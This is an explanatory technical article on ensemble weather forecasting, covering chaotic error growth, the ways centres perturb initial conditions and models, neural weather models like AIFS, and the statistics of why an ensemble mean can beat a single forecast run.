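# Ensemble forecasts from slightly perturbed initial conditions, single forecasts, and AI weather models

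## Background: forecasts, initial states and ensembles

In ensemble forecasting, a forecasting centre runs its weather model many times from slightly different estimates of the present state of the atmosphere, rather than once from the best estimate. Forecasters average the results, which often gives a more accurate forecast than a single run, and use the differences between them to get some idea of how much to trust the forecast. The theory dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and daily practice from the early 1990s. For most of that time, the models computed the weather from the equations of physics.

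Neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat those models on many measures. Some of these networks respond so weakly to small changes in their starting state that the old reasons for averaging forecasts may not apply to them. Hurricanes and typhoons are a good test because a storm's predicted position is easy to average and to check afterwards.

### From observations to a forecast

A numerical weather forecast carries a description of the atmosphere forward in small steps of time. The description, or state, is a very long list of numbers: wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid around the globe. In the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the IFS, the grid points lie about 9 km apart on 137 levels, according to Lang, in *Ensemble Forecasts*, a set of ECMWF lecture slides. The simplest rule for taking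 a step appears in a paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963):

$$X_{n+1} = X_n + F(X_n)\,\Delta t$$

Here $X_n$ is the state after $n$ steps, $F$ is the rate of change that the physical laws imply for that state, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. Lorenz used a refinement that calculates the rate twice and averages the results, and weather centres use more elaborate schemes. In all of these schemes, each state determines the next. The lead time of a forecast is the time between its start and the moment it predicts.

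The rule needs a first state, and no instrument measures one. Satellites, weather stations, aircraft and balloons sample the atmosphere unevenly and with errors. To fill the gaps, a centre takes its own previous forecast for the present moment as a first estimate and corrects it with the new observations. The result is the analysis, the best estimate of the present state, from which the next forecast starts. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) names the method as four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var. It searches for the starting state $x_0$ that makes the following cost as small as possible:

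$$J(x_0) = (x_0-x_b)^{T}B^{-1}(x_0-x_b) + \sum_t \big(H M_t(x_0)-y_t\big)^{T}R^{-1}\big(H M_t(x_0)-y_t\big)$$

The first term penalises distance from the first estimate $x_b$. The second penalises distance from the observations $y_t$ over a window of several hours. $M_t$ runs the model from $x_0$ to time $t$, and $H$ converts the resulting state into what an instrument would have measured. The matrices $B$ and $R$ hold the expected errors of the first estimate and the observations, respectively, so whichever is expected to be less accurate gets less weight.

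Suppose the first estimate of a city's temperature is 11°C, a thermometer reads 13°C, and each has an independent typical error of 1°C. The cost function is then $(x-11)^2 + (x-13)^2$, which is smallest at 12°C. This combined estimate has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.7°C. That is smaller than either error alone, but no finite number of imperfect readings would reduce it to zero. Over an ocean with few instruments, observations correct the first estimate less, so the analysis keeps more of that estimate's error.

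### Five forecasts for one city

In this example with invented figures, the analysis for noon on Monday gives a temperature of 12.0°C for the city. A forecaster runs the model five times to predict the temperature at noon on Thursday, a lead time of three days.

| Run | Monday, at the start (°C) | Thursday, forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Control run | 12.0 | 16 |
| Perturbed member 1 | 11.4 | 18 |
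| Perturbed member 2 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Perturbed member 3 | 12.8 | 20 |
| Perturbed member 4 | 11.3 | 17 |

The control run starts from the unperturbed analysis. Each of the other runs starts from the analysis plus a perturbation, a small change that represents an error the analysis might contain. All five forecasts are members of the ensemble. Their average, 17°C, is the ensemble mean. A centre computes such an average separately for every place and every lead time, and for a storm it can average the predicted positions of the centre. The spread is the standard deviation of the members about the ensemble mean. The deviations here are −1, +1, −3, +3 and 0, their squares average 4, and the spread is 2°C. (Dividing by four instead of five, the usual statistical correction for a small sample, gives 2.2°C.)

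The members' temperature ranking changes between Monday and Thursday. Member 3 stays warmest, but member 2 goes from second warmest to coldest. A perturbation changes the state of the whole atmosphere, and the air that reaches the city on Thursday was somewhere else on Monday.

If Thursday's temperature is 18°C, the ensemble mean is off by one degree and the control run by two. If it is 15°C, the control run is closer. One day can't show which forecast is better, so any claim for the mean has to rest on many cases. The ensemble also gives a rough first estimate of the chance that the temperature will exceed 17.5°C, which the control run alone cannot. Two of the five members exceed that mark, so the estimate is 40%.

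Operational ensembles are larger. ECMWF's has 51 members (the control run and 50 perturbed runs), and Lang describes a version that runs at about 9 km out to 15 days. Until May 2026 ECMWF also issued a separate single forecast called HRES, but by then it duplicated the control run, and a system upgrade removed the duplication (ECMWF, 2026). For the IFS, "the single forecast" and "the control run" now mean the same thing.

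### From Lorenz to daily ensembles

Around 1960, most meteorologists who calculated their forecasts used linear statistics, which predicted tomorrow's weather as a fixed weighted combination of features of today's. Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* recounts how Lorenz set out to compare these procedures with a simplified 12-variable model of the atmosphere, on a computer with 4,096 words of memory. He wanted a model whose weather never repeated exactly.

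In the 1963 paper, Lorenz uses an even smaller system of three equations for a fluid heated from below. He first considers any system that stays within bounds and whose present state determines its future. Because it is bounded, it must eventually come arbitrarily close to a state it has been in before. If nearby states stayed close together forever, the system would from then on nearly repeat its past. So in a system that never settles into such repetition, nearby states must eventually separate. This is sensitive dependence on the initial state, and the computed solutions of the three equations all showed it. In practical forecasting, two states "differing by imperceptible amounts" can therefore lead to quite different weather, and an analysis always differs from the truth by at least that much.

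Lorenz was cautious about applying this to the atmosphere, which might not be deterministic and has not been observed indefinitely. The paper therefore adds an argument that needs neither assumption. Suppose that the records contain two past states so alike that observers could not have told them apart. The weather afterwards must have differed, since the atmosphere has not gone into a cycle, and no method could have forecast both outcomes correctly from the same observations. The paper does not specify how soon the outcomes would diverge, saying it could be "a few days or a few centuries". Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS*, an ECMWF article on forecasts up to six weeks ahead, that most of the information in the initial state is gone after about two weeks.

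In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), Edward Epstein proposed treating the uncertain initial state as a probability distribution and forecasting how that distribution changes. The laws of motion stay deterministic in his scheme, and only the knowledge of the starting point is probabilistic. The distribution follows an equation for the flow of probability, similar to the equation for the flow of mass in a fluid. Nobody can solve this equation exactly in general, so Epstein calculated how the main statistics of the distribution change over time. Lewis (2014), in *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, lists these statistics as the means, variances and covariances of the model's variables.

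The covariances matter because the equations of the atmosphere multiply variables together. Wind, for instance, carries temperature differences along. For two uncertain quantities,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

A single forecast that starts from the mean state leaves out the last term at every step and drifts away from the true mean. Epstein therefore called the deterministic forecast a very low-order approximation. In tests on a small set of equations, the stochastic method had significantly smaller mean square errors, but it needed far more calculation. For a model with $N$ variables, it has to step forward $N$ means and $N(N+1)/2$ variances and covariances, which is nine numbers for three variables and about 500 billion for a million variables.

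Sampling avoids this computation. Forecasters draw a modest number of possible initial states, run the ordinary model from each and calculate statistics from the results. Du and colleagues (1997) describe ensemble forecasting as a finite approximation to a method that is impractical for all but very small models. They credit Cecil Leith's 1974 paper, *Theoretical Skill of Monte Carlo Forecasts*, among others, with showing its advantage over a single run. ("Monte Carlo" means calculation by random sampling.) Leith's result holds only if the initial states are a representative sample of the states the atmosphere might be in, and much of the later work on ensembles is about meeting this condition.

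It took nearly two decades for computers to become powerful enough to run ensembles routinely. Some operational ensembles for forecasts several weeks ahead appeared in 1985, and in 1992 both ECMWF and the US weather service's National Centers for Environmental Prediction began producing them for forecasts several days ahead. The practice has since spread, and ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes a shared archive of ensembles from 13 global centres.

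### Two sources of error

Sensitive dependence concerns errors in the initial state, but errors in the model can also make a forecast wrong. A grid with points 9 km apart cannot resolve an individual thunderstorm cloud, so the model approximates the combined effect of such clouds with a formula called a parametrisation. It treats radiation and turbulence in a similar way.

The two sources separate cleanly over one step. Write $x$ for the true state, $\hat{x}$ for the analysis, $A$ for what the atmosphere does in one step and $M$ for what the model does. The error after that step is

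$$M(\hat{x}) - A(x) = \big[M(\hat{x}) - M(x)\big] + \big[M(x) - A(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the initial error as the model carries it forward, which is zero if the analysis is perfect. The second is the model's own error, which is zero if the model is perfect. After the step, the two add up to a single error, and the next step treats all of it as error in the initial state. This makes it hard to tell, a few days into a real forecast, how much of the error came from each source.

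Perturbing the analysis samples only the uncertainty in the initial state. An ensemble with no other perturbations assumes a perfect model, and its members can agree closely on a forecast that the model consistently gets wrong. ECMWF therefore also varies the model between members. One scheme Lang describes multiplies the combined effect of the parametrisations by a random factor that varies smoothly over space and time. A newer scheme perturbs uncertain quantities inside the parametrisations, closer to where the errors are likely to arise. Neither scheme corrects errors that all members share, and Du and colleagues point out that the practical advantage of an ensemble depends on how deficient its model is.

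### Neural weather models

A neural weather model replaces the physical equations with a network, a large formula whose parameters a computer tunes on examples. Each example pairs the state of the atmosphere at one time with the state some hours later, and training adjusts the parameters until the network's output for the earlier state is close to the later one. To make a forecast, one feeds in today's analysis, then repeatedly feeds the output back in. If each step covers six hours, a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

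The training examples come mostly from a reanalysis, a consistent record of past analyses that a centre produces by reprocessing decades of old observations with one fixed system. A centre's daily analyses are less consistent because each upgrade of the model or the assimilation changes their characteristics. ECMWF's ERA5 is the usual choice of reanalysis. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that neural models depend mostly on ERA5 and the IFS's operational analyses for both training and forecasting.

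ECMWF (2026) trained the second version of its neural ensemble, AIFS ENS, on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022 and then more briefly on operational analyses for 2018 to 2024, without using observations directly. The forecast starts from the same analysis as the IFS control run, on a coarser grid of about 31 km, so any error in that analysis also enters the neural forecast. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS, the first version of AIFS ENS gave worse forecasts from the new system's analyses, and ECMWF had to retrain the network to match the new analyses. An experimental prototype that ECMWF runs in real time steps through the latest 30 hours of observations and forecasts from them without any analysis.

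AI weather models have the same two sources of error. The analysis is still imperfect, and so is the network's version of $M$, though its errors come from training rather than from a parametrisation. The first bracket, which describes how the model carries an initial error forward, may change, because the training examples do not require a network to amplify a small difference as the atmosphere does.

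Neural models can also be either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic model always produces the same forecast from the same initial state, so a single network of this kind can produce an ensemble only if its input is changed. A probabilistic model also takes random numbers as input and produces a different forecast each time, even from the same initial state. ECMWF runs both the deterministic AIFS Single and the probabilistic AIFS ENS, which generates its members by introducing noise within the network, according to ECMWF's newsletter.

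At the end of 2026, both kinds are in daily operational use alongside physics-based models. ECMWF has run AIFS Single since February 2025 and AIFS ENS since July 2025. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reported that NOAA, the US weather service's parent agency, launched a single neural model, a neural ensemble and a hybrid of neural and physics-based ensembles in December 2025. The UK Met Office still relies on a physics-based model for its operational forecasts and is developing a neural one, FastNet.

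## How small initial errors grow, and how perturbations are chosen

How much an error in the initial analysis degrades a forecast depends on the error's size and pattern and on that day's weather. An ensemble's perturbations represent this error, so their usefulness depends on how such errors grow.

### Growth while the error is small

Suppose two runs of the same model start from slightly different states, and let $\delta_n$ be the difference between them after $n$ steps. Under the stepping rule $X_{n+1} = X_n + F(X_n)\,\Delta t$, a small difference changes in each step as

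$$\delta_{n+1} \approx \big[I + F'(X_n)\,\Delta t\big]\,\delta_n$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $F'(X_n)$ is the matrix of derivatives of each variable's rate of change with respect to every variable. Multiplying the brackets for all the steps of a forecast gives the tangent-linear operator $L$, and the final difference is $L\delta_0$. The growth is linear in the sense that doubling the initial error doubles the final error, and reversing its sign reverses the sign of the final error. The error can still grow exponentially with time.

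$L$ amplifies some patterns and damps others. In a made-up system of 100 variables, suppose an error in one variable doubles every day, while an error in any of the other 99 halves. If the initial error has a total size of 1 (the square root of the summed squares) and is spread evenly, each variable is off by 0.1. The total falls to 0.54 after one day and 0.47 after two, then grows to 0.81 after three and 1.6 after four, and doubles daily from then on. An initial error of the same size entirely in the growing variable reaches 16 after four days.

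Given enough time, almost any small error settles into the fastest-growing pattern. Its average growth rate is the leading Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{|\delta_0|\to 0}\,\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{|\delta(t)|}{|\delta_0|}$$

and the doubling time is $D = \ln 2/\lambda$. If a user can tolerate an error of size $\Delta$, the forecast stays useful for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{|\delta_0|} = D\,\log_2\frac{\Delta}{|\delta_0|}$$

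Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain why this formula does not apply directly to the weather. In a turbulent flow, an infinitesimal error grows at the pace of the smallest and fastest eddies, which no conceivable atmospheric model will resolve. Forecasters need the growth rate for errors as large as those in actual analyses. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, put the doubling time of such errors at about one day.

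### Saturation

The difference between two forecasts stops growing once they are no more alike than two randomly chosen weather maps.

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, measured this with forecasts that ECMWF had already made. For each of 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, he compared the one-day forecast for that date with the two-day forecast for the same date, the two-day with the three-day, and so on. Both forecasts in a pair come from the same model, so comparing pairs at successive ranges shows how fast the model's own solutions separate. He used the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up. The smallest differences, about 25 m, took 3.5 days to double. Larger ones grew more slowly and levelled off near 110 m. A simple equation fitted the curves well:

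$$\frac{dE}{dt} = aE - bE^2$$

$E$ is the root-mean-square difference. The first term alone would give exponential growth, and the second halts it at $E = a/b$. The best fit had a limit of 110 m and a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. A difference of 25 m is already 23% of that limit, and the equation gives it a first doubling time of about 3.6 days, close to what he observed.

Estimates of the doubling time have mostly fallen as models have improved. In the first systematic study of error growth, *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (1965), Lorenz found a doubling time of about four days, which varied greatly with the weather situation. In his 1982 paper, he cited estimates of five days by Charney and colleagues in 1966 and three days by Smagorinsky in 1969. He also described a pessimistic view in which more realistic models would keep shortening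 the doubling time and so cancel much of the expected gain in forecast range. Today's figure of one day is consistent with that view, but it is only loosely comparable with 2.4 days because Selz and Craig measure differences in upper-level wind instead of pressure height.

### Sensitive dependence and the butterfly effect

In the three-equation system of 1963, the later state depends continuously on the initial one, so a forecast can stay accurate for any finite time if the initial error is small enough. If the error's doubling time is constant, each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by one doubling time. Extending it by ten doubling times is possible in principle, but requires an initial error about 1,000 times smaller.

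In 1969, Lorenz proposed a much stricter limit on predictability. He argued that in a flow with many scales of motion, two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer notes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that the phrase "butterfly effect" comes from a 1972 talk about this result, although most people connect it with Lorenz's 1963 system.

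Palmer illustrates the limit with a model that starts from perfect observations and forecasts large weather systems accurately for seven days. Its only error is in motions too small for its grid. Halving the grid spacing confines the error to smaller motions, where errors grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the first halving adds only half of the original seven days, the next adds a quarter, and so on. In the table, the first halving adds 3.5 days in both columns.

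| Number of halvings | Useful days if each halving adds 3.5 | Useful days if each halving adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 42 | 13.99 |
| No end | No limit | 14 |

The factor of one half is only for illustration. An argument that Valadão and colleagues credit to Lilly gives a more realistic one. An error in eddies of one size spoils the next larger size in about the time that an eddy takes to turn over. In three-dimensional turbulence, this turnover time is proportional to the eddy's size to the power 2/3, so halving the size multiplies the time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. If $T_0$ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts in infinitely small ones reaches them after

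$$T = T_0\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{T_0}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7\,T_0$$

The result depends on how the flow's kinetic energy is distributed over scales. If the energy at wavenumber $k$ (the inverse of eddy size) falls off as $k^{-5/3}$, as in this example, the sum is finite. If it falls off as $k^{-3}$, eddies of all sizes turn over equally fast, so each halving adds the same time and there is no limit. According to Selz and Craig, the observed atmosphere follows the $k^{-3}$ law at large scales and changes to the $k^{-5/3}$ law at about 400 km. Any finite limit should therefore come from motions smaller than that. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) report in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* that the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with the $k^{-5/3}$ law. Palmer adds that, when he wrote, nobody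 had proved the finite limit for the exact equations of fluid motion.

The case for a limit in the real atmosphere therefore rests mostly on detailed simulations. Selz and Craig describe three stages, following work by Zhang and colleagues from 2007. A tiny error first grows in thunderstorms and other places where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two runs no longer match. Gravity waves and the air flowing out of the cloud tops then spread the difference. *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (2025) describes how this outflow can push the edge of the jet stream to slightly different places in different runs. The difference then grows along with the large highs and lows. In a global simulation on a 2.5 km grid, Selz and Craig found that the energy of the wind differences rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, which means the differences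 in wind speed grew roughly 300-fold.

### How far present forecasts are from the limit

Present analyses contain errors far too large for this sequence to matter much. In *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) investigated how much smaller the errors would have to be. They took 12 real cases and shrank ECMWF's estimate of the initial error in steps from 100% to 0.1%. From each level they ran five forecasts with ICON, the German Weather Service's physics-based model, using a 40 km grid and a random element in the treatment of convection to represent storms too small for the grid to resolve. In their presentation, Selz and colleagues counted a forecast as useful until the differences in upper-level wind reached half of their climatological variance.

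Nearly perfect initial states extended predictability by only four to five days. If errors had doubled every day regardless of their size, a 1,000-fold reduction in initial error would have added ten. Most of the gain came from the first 90% of the reduction. Initial errors larger than about 10% of today's grow mainly through the rotating winds of large weather systems, while smaller ones grow mainly through heat release in convection, and grow faster the smaller they are. The butterfly effect would therefore begin to limit forecasts only once analyses were about ten times as accurate as they are now.

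The estimate assumes that ICON is a perfect model. Using a convection scheme with no random element made predictability from very small errors 5–10% longer. Selz and Craig found the same pattern in a later experiment on one summer case. Each halving of the initial error extended the useful range by the same amount until the error was down to about 10%, and then the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The number of days depends on how much error one tolerates, so the change of slope is the more reliable result. In *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts*, Craig and Selz (2025) report results they call preliminary from a larger set of 183 cases with 20 members each. These results suggest that the limit also varies by region and season. The fast early stage lasted only about a day in those runs. After that, the same large-scale dynamics controlled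 the growth whether the initial error had been large or tiny, so better analyses would help most in the regions and seasons where forecasts are already good.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) had reached a similar view of current forecasts, based on ensemble perturbations in two winter storms. The perturbations had the most power at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that large-scale errors often limit forecasts of even fairly small features.

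*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) goes further and questions whether small-scale errors strongly affect the large scales at all. It reports skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks from a neural model whose initial state was adjusted to reduce the forecast's error, and argues that no initial state should allow this if the two-week limit is real. But the neural model lacks the rapid growth of small errors that produces the limit in physics-based models, so the result may reflect the network more than the atmosphere. The adjustment also depends on how the weather turned out, which forecasters can't know in advance.

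### What a perturbation has to represent

Leith's condition, that the members should be a representative sample of the states the atmosphere might be in, applies to both the size and the structure of the perturbations.

Perturbations should be about as large as the typical analysis error. If errors double every day and the perturbations are half that size, the members on day four are only as far apart as they should have been on day three, and the spread stays a day behind the forecast error until saturation. Perturbations that are too large put the members in states that the observations had practically ruled out, which makes the individual forecasts worse and the ensemble spread too wide.

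As for structure, the analysis error has a history. In slides for an ECMWF workshop, Craig writes one cycle of forecasting and assimilation as follows:

$$e^b = M e^a_{\text{old}} + e^m, \qquad e^a_{\text{new}} = (I - KH)\,e^b + K e^o$$

The model carries the old analysis error $e^a_{\text{old}}$ forward and adds an error $e^m$. The new observations remove part of the resulting error $e^b$ but add their own error $e^o$. As before, $H$ converts a state into what an instrument would measure, and the matrix $K$ weights the observations. The contribution of an old first estimate becomes negligible after 8 to 10 cycles of 12 hours. By then, errors that the model damps have largely disappeared, while errors that it amplifies keep coming back unless observations remove them. Real analysis error therefore contains more of the growing patterns than chance would produce, and it is larger where observations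 are sparse.

### Random noise and bred vectors

The easiest perturbation is an independent random number at every grid point. It can have the right average size and still be a poor sample, because it spreads its energy over all patterns, most of which do not grow. In the 100-variable system above, such an error first shrinks by half and takes several days to grow back. Random noise also lacks the balance between wind and pressure that holds in large weather systems, so the model radiates much of it away as fast waves or smooths it out.

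Idealised turbulence experiments show the same early loss. *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence* (2026) uses a simplified model of a rotating flow. A small disturbance placed inside a vortex lost energy for several small-scale turnover times before growing exponentially. In a cruder model with no spatial layout, Valadão and colleagues found that disturbances smaller than the smallest eddies could shrink by several orders of magnitude before growing, because viscosity damps them before they line up with a growing pattern. Neither is a weather model, but the mechanism is general. Smoother noise with realistic spatial correlations decays less, though it is still not tailored to the day's weather.

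Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay, who worked at the US National Meteorological Center, published a remedy in 1993 that needs nothing except the forecast model. One starts with a random perturbation $b_0$ of a chosen size and runs the model for a few hours with and without it. The difference between the two runs, scaled back to the chosen size, becomes the perturbation for the next cycle:

$$b_{k+1} = s\,\frac{M(x_k + b_k) - M(x_k)}{\lVert M(x_k + b_k) - M(x_k)\rVert}$$

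Here $x_k$ is the unperturbed state at cycle $k$ and $s$ is the chosen size. After some days of this "breeding", the growing patterns dominate the perturbation. In the 100-variable system, the growing variable holds 99.8% of the squared size after four days. The US global ensemble formerly used bred vectors, as *Huge ensembles* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes, and the paper applies them to a neural model. In that study, each bred vector gives two members, one with the vector added to the analysis and one with it subtracted.

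Bred vectors sample errors that have grown in the recent past, much as the assimilation cycle does. The chosen size $s$ matters because errors grow at different rates at different scales. If $s$ is very small, convection dominates the vector. If $s$ is close to the real analysis error, the convective differences saturate and the slower-growing errors in large weather systems dominate, which are the ones that matter for a forecast several days ahead. One weakness of breeding is that independently started vectors tend to converge on the same few patterns, so extra members add less variety than they should. Another is that it depends only on the model's dynamics. A well-observed storm over Europe and an unobserved one over the Southern Ocean get similar perturbations if they are equally unstable, unless the centre adjusts the sizes by region.

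### Singular vectors

ECMWF took a different route, which Franco Molteni and colleagues described in 1996. They looked for the perturbations that would grow most over the coming days. For a fixed period, usually 48 hours at ECMWF, the problem is to find the pattern $v$ that maximises

$$\frac{\lVert L v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where the norm is an energy that combines wind, temperature and surface pressure. If the variables are scaled so that this energy is a plain sum of squares, the solutions satisfy

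$$L^{T}L\,v = \sigma^2 v$$

The $v$ with the largest $\sigma$ is the leading singular vector, and $\sigma$ is its growth factor. Each later one grows most among all patterns at right angles to all the earlier ones. $L$ is too large to store for a weather model, so the computation repeatedly applies the linearised model forward in time and its transpose, the adjoint model, backward.

Singular vectors can differ from bred vectors even in a system of two variables, where $x$ becomes $x + 3y$ in one period and $y$ stays the same. Repeated breeding turns any perturbation towards pure $x$, which does not grow. The leading singular vector is mostly $y$, and it grows 3.3-fold in one period because $y$ adds to $x$. Atmospheric disturbances behave similarly when they draw energy from the surrounding winds for a day or two before reaching their lasting form.

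Singular vectors therefore sample the directions in which initial errors grow most over the chosen period. This makes them efficient with few members, but they are extreme cases rather than a representative sample of analysis error. Their size has to be set separately, the linear calculation fails once the perturbations are large, and the vectors depend on the norm. An energy norm also treats well-observed and poorly observed regions alike. Replacing $\lVert v\rVert^2$ with $v^{T}A^{-1}v$, where $A$ is the covariance matrix of the analysis errors, would in principle penalise unlikely errors, but $A$ is hard to know.

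### Perturbations from data assimilation

An ensemble of data assimilations (EDA) estimates the analysis error by repeating the whole assimilation with perturbed inputs. In the version Lang describes, ECMWF runs 50 perturbed 4D-Var analyses and one unperturbed analysis. For each perturbed analysis, it adds random errors to the observations in line with their expected accuracy, perturbs the sea surface temperature and varies the model. A short forecast from each analysis provides that member's first estimate for the next cycle, so the differences between members grow and are corrected in the same way as real errors.

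The city thermometer example from the background section shows why the EDA's perturbations are the right size. The first estimate and the reading each have a typical error of 1°C, and the analysis is their average. If the members' first estimates vary by 1°C and each member's reading gets a random error of 1°C, the perturbed analyses vary by $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 0.7°C, which is the typical error of the analysis itself. Without a thermometer the variation would stay at 1°C, so the EDA gives larger perturbations where there are fewer observations.

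An ensemble of data assimilations (EDA) captures the uncertainty in the initial conditions only as far as its assumptions hold. If a centre underestimates the errors of a satellite instrument, all the perturbations that depend on that estimate are too small, and an error common to all the analyses never appears as a difference between them. The EDA also needs a lot of computing power. In Lang's account, it runs at a resolution of about 18 km, while the main analysis runs at 9 km.

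ECMWF combines the EDA with singular vectors, which add growth that the EDA perturbations alone tend to lack in the first days. For member $j$, the starting state is

$$x_j = x_a + (e_j - \bar{e}) + \sum_k \alpha_{jk}\,v_k$$

Here $x_a$ is the main analysis, $e_j$ is a six-hour forecast from one of the EDA analyses, and $\bar{e}$ is the average of those forecasts. ECMWF uses short forecasts because the latest EDA analyses are not ready when the ensemble has to start. The $v_k$ are singular vectors and the $\alpha_{jk}$ are random numbers. There are 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics and five for each of up to six tropical cyclones. An earlier version had only 25 EDA members and used each perturbation twice, with a plus and a minus sign. As long as the perturbations grow linearly, the two runs in each pair average to the control run. The newer version drops this pairing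 so that it can use 50 different perturbations.

An ensemble Kalman filter goes a step further and uses the members to decide how much weight the observations get. From $N$ short forecasts $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$, it estimates the covariance of the forecast errors and then corrects each member:

$$P = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{T}, \qquad K = PH^{T}(HPH^{T}+R)^{-1}$$

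$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + K\,(y + \varepsilon_i - Hx_i)$$

$R$ is the expected error covariance of the observations $y$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random observation error for member $i$. Some versions omit $\varepsilon_i$ and adjust the members deterministically. The corrected members can be used directly as starting states for an ensemble forecast. They sample the analysis error given that day's weather and observation network, and the method needs neither an adjoint model nor a separate minimisation for each member.

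Its weakness is that it estimates an enormous matrix from few members. With 50 members, two unrelated places typically show a correlation of about 0.14 by chance, so a temperature reading in Paris would slightly change the analysis in Chile. Centres suppress correlations beyond a certain distance, but this also removes some real ones and can disturb the balance between wind and pressure. Sampling errors also tend to make the members too similar after each correction, so centres usually inflate the differences between them, by an amount set partly by tuning.

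### Perturbing the model as well

Unlike these methods, stochastic physics gives the members different errors during the forecast itself, by adding random variation to the parametrisations. Palmer justifies it with the butterfly effect, arguing that if unresolved motions, however small, can influence resolved ones within a finite time, a fixed formula cannot represent the unresolved motions consistently. Palmer writes that a weather forecast model first included such a scheme in 1999 and that most weather models now have one.

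The random factor in ECMWF's older scheme, SPPT, combines patterns on three scales of space and time. It can make the heating in a storm stronger or weaker but cannot move the heating to a different height. The newer scheme, SPP, applies its perturbations inside the parametrisations, so it can also change the shape of the heating profile, and it keeps local budgets of energy and moisture more consistent, according to Lang.

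Adding random variation to a model can also restore some of the error growth that a coarse grid loses. Craig and Selz started ensembles from very small errors and compared their spread after 12 hours with that of a reference on a 2.5 km grid. A coarser model had far too little spread with an ordinary convection scheme, but a stochastic scheme made the spread much more realistic. ECMWF represents model error the same way in its ensemble of data assimilations (EDA) as in its forecasts, so estimates of model error also affect the initial perturbations.

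## Why the average of many runs can beat one run, and when it does not

Well-chosen perturbations make every member a plausible forecast, but they do not guarantee that their average is more accurate than the control run. On the first day of a forecast, the average and the control run are usually almost the same. A week later the average is clearly better, though it also looks less like real weather.

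### The average minimises squared error

Suppose a forecaster has to give a single number $c$ for an uncertain quantity $X$, such as Thursday's temperature. The expected squared error is

$$E[(X-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + (E[X]-c)^2$$

Here $E$ averages over all outcomes that could follow from what the forecaster knows on Monday. Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c$ equals $E[X]$, the conditional mean. Any other forecast raises the expected squared error by the square of its distance from the conditional mean. This holds for a distribution of any shape, but only for squared error. The median minimizes expected absolute error.

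The ensemble mean estimates the conditional mean. In a perfect ensemble, the members and the real outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, so the mean of $M$ members differs from the conditional mean only by a sampling error with variance $\mathrm{Var}(X)/M$.

A related identity holds for any set of forecasts $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$, however poor they are. If the outcome is $y$, then

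$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-y)^2 = (\bar{x}-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The five forecasts for the city were 16, 18, 14, 20 and 17°C. If the temperature turns out to be 18°C, their squared errors are 4, 0, 16, 4 and 1, which average 5. That average equals the squared error of the 17°C mean, which is 1, plus the squared spread, which is 4. Because the squared spread is never negative, the squared error of the mean can never exceed the average squared error of the members. It can exceed the squared error of the control run, because the control run is not a randomly chosen member.

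### Late in a forecast

After saturation, each run of a perfect model amounts to a random draw from the season's weather. Let $v$ be the climatological variance of the quantity in question. The truth and a single run are then independent draws, each with variance $v$, so the difference between them has variance $2v$. The mean of $M$ runs has a variance of only $v/M$, so its error variance is $v(1+1/M)$. The root-mean-square error of a single run is larger than that of the mean by the factor

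$$\sqrt{\frac{2v}{v(1+1/M)}} = \sqrt{\frac{2M}{M+1}}$$

The ratio of a single run's root-mean-square error to the ensemble mean's is 1.35 for 10 members and 1.40 for 50, and it approaches $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, as the ensemble grows. Averaging cuts the error by 26% with 10 members and by 28.6% with 50, up to a limit of 29.3%. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) credits the $\sqrt{2}$ limit to Leith's 1974 paper. *The Virtues of Ensemble Forecasting* (Toth, Feng and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides for an ECMWF seminar, gives the same maximum and reports negligible benefit for the mean beyond 20 members. By the formula, 20 members give a 27.5% reduction.

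This gain requires no knowledge of the coming weather. Forecasting the climatological average for the date gives an error variance of $v$, slightly lower than the ensemble mean's.

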